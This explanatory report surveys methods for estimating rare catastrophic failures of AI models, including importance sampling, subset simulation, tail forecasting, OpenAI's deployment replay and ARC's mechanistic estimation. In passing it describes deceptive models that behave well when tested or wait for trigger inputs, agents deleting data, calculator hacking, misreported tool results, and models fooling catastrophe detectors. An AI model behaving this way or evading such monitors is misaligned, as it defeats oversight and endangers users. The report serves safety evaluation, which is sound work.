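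Calculating χ² exactly requires already knowing about all the failures. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable while the sample misses a whole class of failures. Long outputs add to the difficulty because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differ by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

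A developer can make the extreme overestimates much smaller by drawing a fixed share of the outputs, say 10%, from the original model, because no weight can then exceed 10. With version B, however, fewer than one run in 1,000 would include a deletion, so the developer would still usually get the low figure.

Importance sampling is better at showing that a system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If a developer settles on the altered model, then draws fresh samples and gets an estimate of one in 1,000, the true probability is at least one in 20,000, with 95% confidence. The developer cannot get a comparable upper bound without assuming that the altered model covers all the failures that matter.

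### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting a model's internal activity toward the unwanted behavior, then blending in the original model to keep the weights moderate. They drew 1,000 answers from the altered model for each StrongREJECT request. For most requests, the resulting estimate was close to the one from sampling 10,000 answers directly. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

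They also tried the method on two failures that harmless questions can trigger: sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, where it makes up facts. They used 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

The comparison with direct sampling leaves out every request for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides almost no evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Even when ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request to Phi-4, Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 in a trillion, which their direct samples could not confirm.

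The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each while keeping the meaning, and this often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to choose each of the 26 wordings, the average would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original. When sampled directly, the rewordings with the highest estimates soon produced harmful answers.

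Even an accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in use. Angell and colleagues took estimates for some of the wordings and used extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among the rest.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell's method needs examples of the failure to build and tune the altered model, and these are hard to get if the failure happens once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model toward something that is easier to measure and makes the failure more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the training target might be the delete command alone. The training also penalizes the copy for moving away from the original, to keep it from producing only a few easily found failures. The penalty cannot restore a class of failures that the training signal does not cover.

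Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of the events, a particular token appears somewhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. They chose such simple events because their probabilities can also be estimated another way. At every step, the model assigns some probability to the target token, even when it picks a different one. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary outputs until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, to which every output contributes. For the rarest events, the standard errors of these reference values were around 1%.

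The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, counting the training of the copy. For 50-token outputs and events rarer than one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 outputs.

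With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability could easily be one in 67 million. A developer who must show that a failure is rarer than one in 100 million should therefore look for an estimate below about one in 1.5 billion.

The method's gains were much smaller for more complicated events. The largest gain was 35 times when three tokens had to appear in a set order, and 11 times when they could appear in any order. For combinations that turned up once in a few hundred outputs, training made the method use far more compute than direct sampling. Errors were larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small.

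The company's agent is a much harder case. Its limit of about 3 failures in 100 billion actions is more than 30 times lower than the probability of the rarest event in these tests, and a failure might take many steps and thousands of tokens.

### Searching for unusual inputs

When failures come from unusual inputs, the same formula applies with inputs in place of outputs. The tester samples more heavily from inputs likely to cause failures, then reweights the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems that current models almost always solve. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions per template. Every version has a known answer, so they needed no judge. The model answered each version several times, and they counted a failure if its most common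 answer was wrong.

The failures clustered on a few values. In one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The researchers' procedure starts with random versions and, after each round, raises the sampling probability of the values that appeared in failures. After ten rounds, it uses the resulting distribution for importance sampling.

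The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with that multiplication. Most of the others were below ten, and there was hardly any saving where failures were scattered. These comparisons reused stored answers, 16 to 40 for each version, because generating new ones would have cost too much.

The estimates separate models that ordinary test scores cannot. On one template, all three models that Kim and colleagues tested were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three fall well short of five nines, or 99.999% accuracy. Where a model never failed, the procedure had no failures to learn from, so Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053%, about what a million trials without a failure would support.

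A template also provides a convenient reference distribution, in which every combination of values is equally likely. Staff requests to the company's agent have no list of blanks or known odds for each value. To use this method on the agent, a developer would first need a model of those requests, and any estimate would depend on the model's accuracy.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of milder events, each of which includes the next. If Fₘ is the failure and F₁, F₂ and so on are the milder events that lead up to it, then

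P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Four factors of 0.1 multiply to one in 10,000, yet a few hundred samples are enough for a fair estimate of each factor.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on models that they could reach only by sending prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, estimates how often answers become extremely long or repetitive, which wastes computing power. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, it went as follows:

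1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those answers, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 878 tokens. The longest 10% of answers in this new group had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They did the same again from 1,719 tokens, and the cutoff for the longest 10% rose to 8,118.
4. They repeated the process once more from 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers reached the target of 20,000.

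The estimate from 3,700 prompts is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would find about one such answer on average. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 prompts. In nearly every GPT-5.4 answer that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens and left no visible text.

A fixed random procedure built each of these prompts from tokens in a small open model's vocabulary, whether or not the tokens made sense together. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. In tests on open models, switching the model that supplied the vocabulary changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude.

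Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Such measures can still be useful for comparing models. On the same prompts, the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.1% to 100% across ten open models. When the researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations, the averaged estimates agreed in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

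Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close a harmless answer came to failure. Length works well for this, but Yang and colleagues point out that there may be no natural score for progress toward an event such as the deletion of important data. Even with a score, the early stages can discard prompts that would have led to a failure if that failure appears suddenly, while similar prompts get ordinary answers. Like a track record, subset simulation works best when severe failures have milder forms.

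### Which errors matter most

Squared relative error is a common way to score these methods, but it works badly for tiny probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that a method that always returns zero gets a penalty of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high gets 81. For a safety decision, returning zero is usually the worse mistake.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that lets the user set the relative penalties. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

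B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

A small positive ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally, after an adjustment for how rare the event is. With α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times the penalty for the overestimate.

They then compared four methods on three very small language models, with one to four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular token the model's top-ranked output, for probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, a method related to subset simulation that works on a model's internal activity did best on two of the models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, a method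 that tends to overestimate did best. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest events, because none of the sampled inputs triggered them.

The reference values for this comparison came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in a sample of that size, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons without the noisiest values. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behavior.

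### Using an estimate in a release decision

All of these methods estimate how often the catastrophe detector raises a flag, which may differ from how often harm occurs. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, the rate of flags stays near or above one in 100,000 however safe the model is. A much lower estimate would only mean the sample had missed the false alarms. The tests that reached rates of one in a billion avoided this problem by using events that a simple program can recognize exactly. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses.

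The methods of Angell and Yang require the model's weights, so an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to use them. Angell tested only single requests to models that do not reason before answering. Angell describes how to extend the method to conversations, but this would require a simulated user, whose behavior would become part of the reference distribution.

A company could still use importance sampling to screen its agent. It might list sensitive requests, set a limit on the failure probability for each, and reject the agent if any estimate exceeded 20 times its limit. By Markov's inequality, an agent that met the limit for a given request would fail the check for that request at most 5% of the time. The number of dangerous agents the rule would catch depends on whether the altered versions fail in the same ways as the originals, which the company cannot tell from the estimates.

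## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from smaller tests

People send a released model far more requests than any test contains, and some of those requests will be riskier than anything in the test. To predict failures after release, a developer can extend the pattern in the test results to a larger number of requests, or rerun past conversations using the new model and count the failures.

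### Extending the pattern in a test

Two queries that both get a harmless answer in a test can still have very different probabilities of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference to forecast, for example, whether any of 10,000 jailbreaks will work when 100 similar ones have failed. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces a failure.
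2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, and turn the resulting score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the plot of ln(1/n) against the score is nearly straight at the top. Jones and colleagues chose this pattern by analogy with how language models improve during training. They then checked it against data, but no theorem guarantees that a particular model's failures follow it.

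Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% of them fail with a probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest single request fails with a probability of one in 10,000. On the fitted line, −ln p then shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Riskiest request in | Probability of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
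| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The same curve gives the share of requests whose probability of failure exceeds any chosen level. It also gives the chance that n requests, each answered once, produce at least one failure. That chance can be high even when no single request is very risky.

### How accurate the forecasts were

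Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most of the tests, a failure meant that the tested model gave one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because the researchers could calculate its probability without drawing samples. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

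Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were small, so even these misses were usually small in absolute terms.

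About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a more realistic definition of failure. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. They looked at cases where no test query failed more than half the time but a later one did. The method correctly forecast this in 75% of those cases.

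The forecasts were also somewhat useful for making decisions. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap AI model and an expensive one for generating attacks on a fixed budget. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance sampling estimates, which count any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

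1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test queries fail more than a tenth of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will fail that often. To check the formula, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to the test and the other 70% to represent later use. The forecasts were close to the results.

This was an easier problem than the one Jones studied. The later set was little more than twice the size of the test, and because each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every later query closely resembled one in the test. Angell and colleagues also did not fit a curve to the tail, so their formula assigns zero probability to a query riskier than the riskiest one in the test.

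### A group of requests that the test misses

Now suppose that one in 50,000 of the company's requests arrives while the backup system is down, and that the agent destroys data on half of those requests. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including no such requests, in which case the ten highest scores and the fitted line would be unchanged. The line puts the riskiest of 100,000 requests at a 1.7% probability of failure, but a set that large has an 86% chance of including at least one request with a 50% probability. Over a day of one million requests, the fitted curve implies about one failure, but the requests that arrive during outages add another ten.

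The company could not detect this error from the test results, even though the example satisfies the method's main assumption that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. To have a 95% chance of including at least one request from an outage, the company would need to test about 150,000 requests, which would remove much of the benefit of forecasting from a small test.

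Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, for example because attackers adapt to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer with an older model already in use has a large supply of real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these requests to forecast a new model's failures. The researchers sample conversations with the older model at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and AI graders count the known kinds.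 The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

They applied this method, called Deployment Simulation, to four releases of the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT. They used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

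For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, along with the scoring rules, in a public registry before looking at the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

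A few of the results show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
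| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The median is about the same for the paper's 20 GPT-5.4 rates. Five of those forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all too low.

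However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5, and a worst error of about fivefold, compared with 21-fold for the simulation. On the registered scoring rule, Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either this assumption or estimates based on OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.

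The simulation was more useful when behavior changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the assumption of no change. Across three releases, it also correctly forecast whether disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases with a change that large, compared with seven for the tests with difficult prompts. The simulation can therefore help a developer judge whether a new model will be worse than the old one, even if the exact rates are unreliable.

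Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers established this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations, which should have reproduced its actual rates but often did not. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected.

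### Calculator hacking and the detection floor

Calculator hacking means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though this were a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their study was retrospective, but the simulation's audit identified the behavior, and they write that the audit "would have surfaced" it before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. The simulation also badly misjudged how often GPT-5.4 would do this.

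OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each action by the company's agent counts as a message, a failure at that rate would happen five times a day. The company's target of about 3 failures in 100 billion actions is more than 100,000 times lower. If a forecast of one in 200,000 were too low by the same factor as the forecast for calculator hacking, the agent would fail about 100 times a day.

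New kinds of failure are harder to rule out. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers found none in an audit of about 700,000 real conversations. They calculate that this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind with ten or more examples. For the agent, that rate would mean about 29 failures a day.

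A larger sample would lower these limits only slowly. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate such rare failures with a form of importance sampling.

### What registration adds to a track record

A developer who describes a track record after the fact can choose which failures to count, over what period and by what definition. Registration fixes these choices in advance and lets outsiders see any later changes. Williams and colleagues report that after seeing the GPT-5.4 results, they found two mistakes that had favored their method, and that correcting them weakened its apparent advantage.

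Registered forecasts also create a record of the method's errors, which a company can use to set a release rule. Suppose it will tolerate a certain failure in at most 10 of every 100,000 replies. To allow for another 21-fold error, it would have to reject any model with a forecast above about 0.5 in 100,000. That is the detection floor, so the company could not enforce a stricter limit with the same allowance. If the simulation became accurate to within a factor of 2.5, the company could enforce a limit as low as about 1.2 in 100,000.

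Outside evaluators can run a weaker version of the method without a developer's private data. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. They identified the better of two models about 64% of the time by replaying WildChat conversations.

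### When new uses differ from past ones

Replaying an agent's work is more complicated because the agent acts on other systems. Letting a candidate agent repeat last month's tasks on live databases could destroy data. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the record of the original session, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate AI judge, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

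A realistic simulation still covers only the kinds of requests people made to the older model. Users may give a more capable model harder tasks, and new tools allow failures that could not occur in past conversations. For GPT-5.4, changes in users' requests caused smaller forecasting errors than flaws in the simulation, but the model was replacing a similar one in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the company let its new agent approve payments as well as manage files, a replay of last year's requests would contain no payments, so a forecast of zero wrongly approved payments would not be evidence that the agent handles payments correctly.

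## Estimating failure probability from a model's internal structure

Sampling and replay can be used to estimate the probability of a failure only if the developer sees some failures, or at least some near misses. The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. Similarly, someone who knows that a lock has four dials with ten digits each can calculate that a random combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, without knowing the correct combination.

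### Catastrophes that a red team does not find

The quantity to estimate is still P(C(M(x)) = 1), the probability that the catastrophe detector C flags what the system M does on an input x from the distribution D. If C is also a neural network, M and C together form one larger network that outputs 1 on a catastrophic input and 0 on any other, and the task is to estimate its average output. The center assumes that running C on every action the deployed system takes would require too much compute, so the developer cannot block whatever C flags.

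Developers usually reduce such failures by adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that trigger C and the developer trains M until those inputs no longer do. This fixes only the kinds of failure that the team finds. If the team tries a million prompts and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, just as it would with a perfectly safe model. But the team's way of writing prompts defines a distribution over inputs, which can serve as D. With a good enough estimate of the failure probability over D, the developer could distinguish M from a perfectly safe model and train M to lower the estimate.

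The center is especially concerned with deceptive models, which have harmful aims but behave well whenever they think they are being tested. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from that year, but a capable model might notice an error, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests filling in such details at random. Testers then don't need to find a convincing combination, as long as the distribution contains some and the estimate reflects them.

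The estimate could also be quite rough. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would almost never take one by accident. Suppose a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in 10¹² inputs, while a benign model acts catastrophically once in 10³⁰. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish the two models.

A former researcher at the center raises a harder case in an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation*. In it, a model fails only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor today. Any distribution that testers can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so even an exact estimate would be too small to stand out. Hilton hopes that testers can define a distribution indirectly, by a property that its inputs must have, and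 that an algorithm can analyze it without producing any examples. The former researcher knows of no worked-out solution.

### Following a distribution through the layers

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before, combines them using the network's weights, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Alignment Research Center illustrates its approach with a procedure that pushes a whole distribution through these layers instead of one input at a time:

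1. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. This requires the average of each number, its variance, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together.
2. Calculate the averages, variances and covariances of the next layer's activations.
3. Model those activations as a Gaussian with the same averages, variances and covariances, although their true distribution usually has a different shape.
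4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the probability that the output is 1.

The third step can badly distort estimates of small probabilities. For example, if a single Gaussian activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then after ReLU its average is about 0.40 and its standard deviation about 0.58. The true probability that the result exceeds 4 is about one in 32,000, but a Gaussian with this new average and standard deviation puts it at about one in 3 billion.

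The center points out two deeper flaws. One is that the procedure does not keep track of how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer passes on x together with h(x), where h is a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, but a procedure that cannot analyze h treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match at 50%.

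Modeling all the layers together would avoid that mistake but introduce the other flaw. If the model of the activations allows only combinations that some real input produces, it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only by including a real catastrophic input, which may be infeasible to find. If the model also allows impossible combinations, it can be badly wrong about a network that checks its own work, because it predicts occasional failures on checks that the network always passes. The center concluded that it should work with summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without tying them to one complete probability distribution.

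### Three conditions at one in a million each

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has a simpler example of what structure can provide. Suppose an analysis of C shows that it flags an action only if three conditions all hold. For the company's agent, they might be that the action deletes a live database, deletes its backups and switches off the alarm. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

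10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A developer can get this estimate from about three million samples, one million for each condition, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. Both figures are minimums, because samples of that size would yield only about one occurrence of the event being counted. Measuring each condition to within about 10% would take some 300 million samples in all, still a tiny fraction of the number needed for direct sampling.

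The method needs fewer samples almost entirely because it assumes the three conditions are independent. Suppose one request in a billion is an order to retire a server completely, and the agent responds by doing all three things. These requests raise the probability of each condition by only 0.1%, so each still holds for about one input in a million. But the probability of a catastrophe is at least one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate. At a million actions a day, the company should expect a catastrophe about every three years, while the estimate implies one every 2.7 billion years. Three million samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such a request.

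The former researcher argues similarly in *Low Probability Estimation* that a correlation like this one belongs to the requests people make, so analyzing the model's internals may not reveal it. According to the essay, the center answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows", meaning the correlations encoded somewhere in its weights. This standard makes some sense for a model that is waiting for an opportunity, since its plan depends on when it expects one. It is much less helpful for accidental failures, because there is little reason for a model to encode how often odd requests will make it fail. The former researcher spent a year at the center trying to understand what this standard means and still could not explain it.

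### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the center settled on a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. Let θ be the network's parameters, π the explanation and G the estimator. The main condition is

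E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

M includes the catastrophe detector. The input to M has two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples. G may take about as much time as running the network 1/ε² times, and π may be about the same length as θ. The context prevents cheating, since π could otherwise just contain the answer.

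G must also be "mechanistic", a term that the Alignment Research Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator has to deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, yet the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Someone relying on sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would stay near 0, because those 100 inputs are a negligible share of the total, unless π contains a reason for the others to behave the same way. People need not be able to understand π, which might be as complicated as the network.

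Matching sampling would be a modest achievement for rare failures, because an estimator that always returns zero already satisfies the inequality when the failure probability p is below about 1/N, where N is the number of samples. For safety, the center therefore relies on its expectation that a method able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, which have a great deal of structure to exploit. A developer would also have to find π. The center conjectures that a second process, running alongside training, could build it with about as much compute as the training itself.

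### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

Sampling did better in the center's first experiments. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran a test much like Parulekar and Liu's, in which the stand-in for a catastrophe is a small language model ranking a particular token first. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

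In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the better method based on internals splits the activations of the model's last layer into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion combinations. This method beat a simple Gaussian fit, which was hardly better than guessing the same number every time, but two versions of importance sampling did better still. The researchers add that they had not tried more advanced sampling methods, which might have widened importance sampling's lead.

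Wu and Hilton still preferred methods that use a model's internals, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. They consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so a search would find no examples. Treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of the probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

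The Alignment Research Center then turned to simpler problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that can compete with sampling on several of them, including estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. The largest advance so far concerns networks with random weights, which every network has when training begins. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks of the kind described above.

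Wu and colleagues extend the Gaussian procedure by tracking more statistics, called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. If a network has n activations per layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

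On networks with 256 activations per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest setting of K. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in wall-clock time the unoptimized code was often slower than sampling.

The rare-event tests used a modified final step that makes the network output 1 only when a value exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. Direct sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that accuracy. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

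Training removes the conditions that make this method work. In a wide random network, the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian matter most, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. The center hopes to track these with an explanation that it updates at every training step, and expects this to be much harder than its work so far. The random networks with four hidden layers had about 330,000 weights, but the center's *AlgZoo* says that a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling would be "a major research breakthrough" for a trained network with only 432 parameters.

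A model in public use is far beyond what these methods can handle. *Low Probability Estimation* asks how often ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with a death threat. The paper considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because the text could reach such an ending in so many ways. If the model can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there. No developer can currently use these methods to support a release. Even the 2026 theorem bounds only the average error over random draws of the weights, not the error for a particular trained network.

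### Objections to the detector and to estimation itself

The scheme needs a catastrophe detector, and the Alignment Research Center admits that it doesn't know how to build a good enough one. Its default plan is for a weaker, trusted AI system to examine each action the stronger one proposes. The weaker system would get more time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. The center has put little work into this because it considers estimation more likely to fail, but a developer would need both a detector and a way to estimate. Flagging whatever the weaker system doesn't understand could also cause false alarms, and even rare ones would hide a deceptive model that misbehaves only once in a trillion times.

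A model smarter than its detector might also learn to fool it. The center replies that an unreliable detector can be enough. If C recognizes only one harmful action in 1,000, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000, but it may still be far above the estimate for a benign model. This argument fails if C has no chance of recognizing some harmful actions and the model knows which ones.

For that case, the Alignment Research Center plans to add an anomaly detector A. The detector would start from an explanation of why C normally outputs 0, and A(x) would equal 1 whenever C outputs 0 for some other reason. Training would then lower the average of max(C(M(x)), A(x)), so that the model has to look safe for the usual reason. But the center has not yet solved the problem of producing such an explanation for a trained network.

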